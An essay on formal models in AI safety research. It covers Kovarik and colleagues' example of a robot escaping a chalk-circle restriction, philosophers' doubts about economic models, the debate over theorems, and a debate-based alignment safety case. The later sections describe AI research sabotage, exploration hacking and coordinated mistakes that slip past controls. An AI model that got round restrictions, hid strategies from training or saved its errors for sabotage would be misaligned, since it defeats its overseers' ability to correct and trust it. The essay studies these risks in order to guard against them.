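Kovarik and colleagues illustrate four ways round a restriction with the example of a robot that has been told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper that nobody has told to stay inside, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never thought of. To include these possibilities, a model needs, respectively, other agents that respond flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, and processes unknown to the designer.

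They add that, for any argument, the modeller must have tried to make the model at least somewhat accurate, so she can't invent a speed for the Moon. For rigorous theory, they also want the model to be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal.

However, each of the other conditions seems to make the model harder to solve. The real world contains everything in the table, but nobody can solve it. Experts can solve simple Markov decision processes and some versions of poker, but these leave out most of what the argument is about. The cleaning model, for example, treats "clean" as a basic element and contains nothing that the robot could take apart. Researchers could turn to experiments instead, but these might require building the systems they are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues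 conclude that if AI poses a risk of extinction, the mechanism might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

### Whether the conditions are too strict

The conditions for a model of the AI argument seem stricter than those for the rocket model. Alice and Bob's model may assume that the Moon moves without including the gravity that moves it, but a model of the AI argument has to represent the reasons for each step. Under the rocket model's conditions, it could assume that the designers have specified their goal imperfectly and work out what follows.

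Kovarik and colleagues could reply that astronomers have watched the Moon move, whereas nobody has watched designers specify a goal for an arbitrarily powerful agent. This is a good reason to look for separate evidence of the first step, but it doesn't show that the evidence must come from the same model as the rest of the argument. The world of farms and factories doesn't meet most of their conditions, since survival is defined as having 20 units of farmland and the agent has no restrictions to get round. It still exposed a gap between an imperfect goal and a fatal one. It could also help to fill that gap, because it shows that leaving farms out is worse than weighting them slightly wrongly. Kovarik and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who formalise the intuition that leaving out some of what people want can be catastrophic.

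Their idea of solvability is also stricter than many proofs need. To prove that the best plan is harmful, a theorist only has to show that one harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one. The proof about the cleaning robot works this way, so a reader can follow it without finding the robot's best action.

Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might split the question into independent sub-problems, each with a manageable model. *Simulation and adequacy for purpose* (2022) makes a similar proposal for large simulations that scientists can't easily check against data. Even if no single model is enough, a suitable collection may improve scientists' understanding and help them build better models.

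But the sub-problems may not be independent. Perhaps a more capable agent would be better both at getting round restrictions and at working out what its designers meant. Someone who studied misunderstood goals with a weak agent and restrictions with a strong one might then find support for both steps, although no single agent had both problems. She would need a model that included the connection to discover this. A model can therefore be informative without meeting the conditions, but they are a useful checklist for drawing a conclusion about the whole argument from one model.

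### The feeling of understanding

Some philosophers doubt that people understand anything about the world through models like these. Julian Reiss pointed out that three popular claims cannot all be true: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts explain. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *It's Just a Feeling*, deny that the models explain. The models they discuss describe ideally rational people and firms, and many models of AI agents are similar.

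One of their examples is Hotelling's model of where shops locate, which many economists think explains why competitors end up close together. Suppose two shops sell the same product at opposite ends of a street. Each resident buys one item from whichever shop is cheaper after adding the trouble of getting there to the price, with a walk along the whole street counted as £1. The product costs the shops nothing. One shop moves a quarter of the way towards the other, and both then adjust their prices. The result depends on how the trouble grows with distance.

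| | Before the move | Trouble proportional to distance | Trouble proportional to distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Price | £1.00 | £1.08 | £0.81 |
| Profit per resident | £0.50 | £0.59 | £0.44 |

The shop gains the same number of customers either way, but it should move closer in one case and stay where it is in the other. Alexandrova and Northcott say that anyone who thought the model had shown them why shops cluster must have understood it less well than they supposed, because a small change to a minor assumption reverses the result.

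Alexandrova and Northcott's main evidence comes from auction design, where mistakes are expensive and easy to see. In the models, open auctions help bidders share information, so the items go to the people who value them most. But if some items are worth more together, as licences for neighbouring regions might be, many other effects matter too. Careful designers therefore tested their ideas in experiments. Alexandrova and Northcott credit the models with inspiring these ideas, but hold that the explanation came from the tested ideas.

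Perhaps the models seem to explain so much because they make an outcome less surprising, which is easy to mistake for finding its cause. People are also very good at making up explanations after the fact, and training makes some explanations come to mind more readily. Alexandrova and Northcott cite evidence that the more game theory people study, the more they see social life as a series of games. Similarly, an engineer who has learned the length model may see padding everywhere and blame it for a problem that corrupted documents caused.

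They also draw on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares the "aha" feeling of explanation to an orgasm: the feeling encourages people to form theories, as orgasm encourages them to reproduce. The feeling doesn't show that a theory is correct, just as an orgasm doesn't show that conception has occurred. J. D. Trout had already argued that the sense of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is correct, because it often comes from hindsight and overconfidence.

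Henk de Regt replies to Trout that scientific understanding requires an intelligible theory, one whose consequences scientists can recognise and use, rather than this feeling. This answers the charge that understanding is only a feeling, since people can feel that they understand and still fail an exam. But it doesn't fully remove the danger, because someone could work out every consequence of Hotelling's model, pass any exam on it, and still be wrong about why the shops in her town are close together.

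A defender of the model can also cite the reversal. Someone who has worked through both versions knows that a shop that moves closer to its rival gains customers but may have to cut its prices, and that its best location depends on which effect is larger. That is worth knowing, although she would have to study actual shops to explain their locations. Alexandrova and Northcott admit that the feeling of explanation is some evidence that a model explains, particularly when many intelligent economists share it, but they think the evidence against is stronger.

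Northcott has since argued that the important question is how well models actually explain, not what they could explain in principle. This states the objection better, because describing an imaginary case in which a false model explains something cannot settle how well real models do. Northcott (2021), in *Economic theory and empirical science*, argues that economics invests too much in orthodox theory. Someone who thinks that models give real understanding could still agree, if experiments would give more understanding for the same effort.

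### The dispute over theory in AI safety

AI safety researchers disagree about theory in much the same way. In the 2025 forum post *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, Dmitry Vaintrob complains that slogans for and against theory dominate the debate, and that funders hand out millions of dollars based on them. He thinks more theory is necessary for any reasonable understanding of AI safety, but says that some theoretical projects are an excuse for scientists to fund their hobbies, and that others are word salad that funders can't recognise as empty. He also describes "elegance traps", in which researchers with a good early result keep extending their programme long after it stops producing anything new.

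On the other side, he says, people who have learned to distrust ungrounded research often dismiss anything they don't understand, including small ideas that would obviously improve existing methods. He also notes some great scientists, such as Dirac, pursued ideas because they were elegant, long before others accepted or applied them. But testing and explaining those ideas better might have brought the breakthroughs sooner.

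The strongest case for theorems is that they can apply to systems nobody has tested. The forum post *a brief case for theorems* defends them. A theorem covers everything that meets its assumptions, not only the systems and situations somebody has tried. That could include a much more capable system, one that another AI has designed, or a situation quite unlike training. If developers may get only one chance with a dangerous system, they need some way to reason beyond their tests.

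The best reply is that reality keeps departing from assumptions in ways theorists didn't expect. For example, the equation for infinitely small training steps gave the wrong answer for the strong pattern when the steps were large. Sceptics would therefore rather test systems early and often, learn from the failures and improve the next system. They say that if developers have only one chance, the priority should be finding ways to give them more.

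If a theorem proves that a system is safe whenever certain assumptions hold, engineers who are 95 per cent sure that all the assumptions hold can be at least 95 per cent sure that the system is safe. But if they know that one of the assumptions is false, the theorem alone guarantees nothing about the system. They would also have to show that the conclusion still holds when the assumption is only roughly true, and most theorems about idealised agents don't show this. So theorems help most when their assumptions are easier to check than safety itself.

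In the discussion of *a brief case for theorems*, one commenter doubted that theorems had helped in any other field of security, such as crash tests, burglar-proof homes or military counter-intelligence. Another replied that makers of highly secure computer systems often prove those systems secure, and that cryptocurrencies rely on theorems about how their users reach agreement. These examples show that theorems can improve security, but the theorems are about programs and rules that people wrote. Developers don't write a trained network's behaviour this way, and usually can't state exactly what it should do.

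*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write ordinary software with proofs of correctness, but argues that this is no substitute for making AI systems themselves safe. Such software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using trained systems for them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that safety will come from many imperfect layers of defence rather than a single brilliant idea. Theorems could still be useful in one of those layers, where researchers would rely on each theorem less than if it had to guarantee safety alone.

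### From exploring an idea to justifying deployment

How accurate a model needs to be depends on what people will use it for. A researcher exploring an idea needs assumptions that are consistent and clear enough to reason with. To choose an experiment, she also needs the proposed mechanism to be plausible enough to be worth testing. A developer changing how she trains a system needs the model to be right about which changes help, at least over the range she will use. To justify deploying the system, she needs evidence that each assumption behind her conclusion is close enough to the truth for that system, because a mistake could harm people.

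Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what this last use would require. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system will be safe. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research for an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and then sends out something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that the AI might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data.

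People may be unable to judge such a system's work directly, so developers would train it through debate. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one AI breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They repeat this until the claims are simple enough to judge, and a program that imitates human judges then decides the outcome. Suppose every claim splits into ten, six times over. A complete check would require judging a million simple claims, but a debate follows a single path to one of them. If both sides play well, the result should indicate how the complete check would have turned out.

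The original theory of debate includes a theorem that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with realistic limits can get correct answers to a very large class of problems, including many that no practical computer could solve. Experiments with human debaters drew attention to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. The theorem doesn't account for these arguments, because debaters with unlimited computing power would always find the flaw. Real debaters might know that an answer is wrong but be unable to say where the argument for it fails, so a dishonest debater could at least force a draw.

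The new version of debate is meant to solve this problem. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would then have to establish.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power could play nearly perfectly | A proof | Uncertain for the new version |
| Nearly perfect debates give almost the same answers as the complete check | A proof | Buhl and colleagues were optimistic, but called it an open question |
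| Small errors in the probabilities don't change those answers | Unknown | They left the evidence blank |
| Training has settled down | Diminishing returns from more training, and sensible-looking answers | Developers could observe this |
| It has settled on nearly perfect play | Evidence that the debaters aren't avoiding better strategies | Nobody knew how to get it reliably |
| Human judges make few systematic mistakes | Trial debates, some with known answers | Little data, and results may not carry over to questions nobody can check |

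Even if both proofs succeeded, they would show only that honest debaters do best when both sides play nearly perfectly, not that training produces such debaters. As evidence that it could, Buhl and colleagues cite a theorem about games simple enough to list every strategy in a table, but they call this evidence weak because debate is not that kind of game. Training might also get stuck on other strategies. The cleaning robot might miss the photograph by chance, but a debater might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of any reliable protection against it as a major gap.

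The last part of the case is that a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. The developers would keep training the system while they use it, to stop its error rate from rising, and reset the datacentre after each run. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in a thousand is a mistake, and successful sabotage takes ten mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But if the system makes its mistakes in groups of ten, one run in ten will contain enough for sabotage at the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the remaining mistakes could be coordinated. They assume the worst about the harm each mistake does, and warn that their argument fails if different runs can work together. A developer who used the calculation for independent mistakes would also need evidence that a system trying to cause harm couldn't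 save its mistakes for one run.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, based on tests of the system's behaviour or on how it works inside, so that the case doesn't depend on any one argument being perfect. As with the mistakes, combining arguments helps much less if they fail for the same reason.

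*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of alignment safety cases. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a system that developers have already built. If engineers have the better approach, developers should use formal models long before they decide whether to deploy a system, when a model only has to reveal a possible failure to be useful. The debate sketch has already been of some use in this way. Writing it helped Buhl and colleagues identify what was missing, and it became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.
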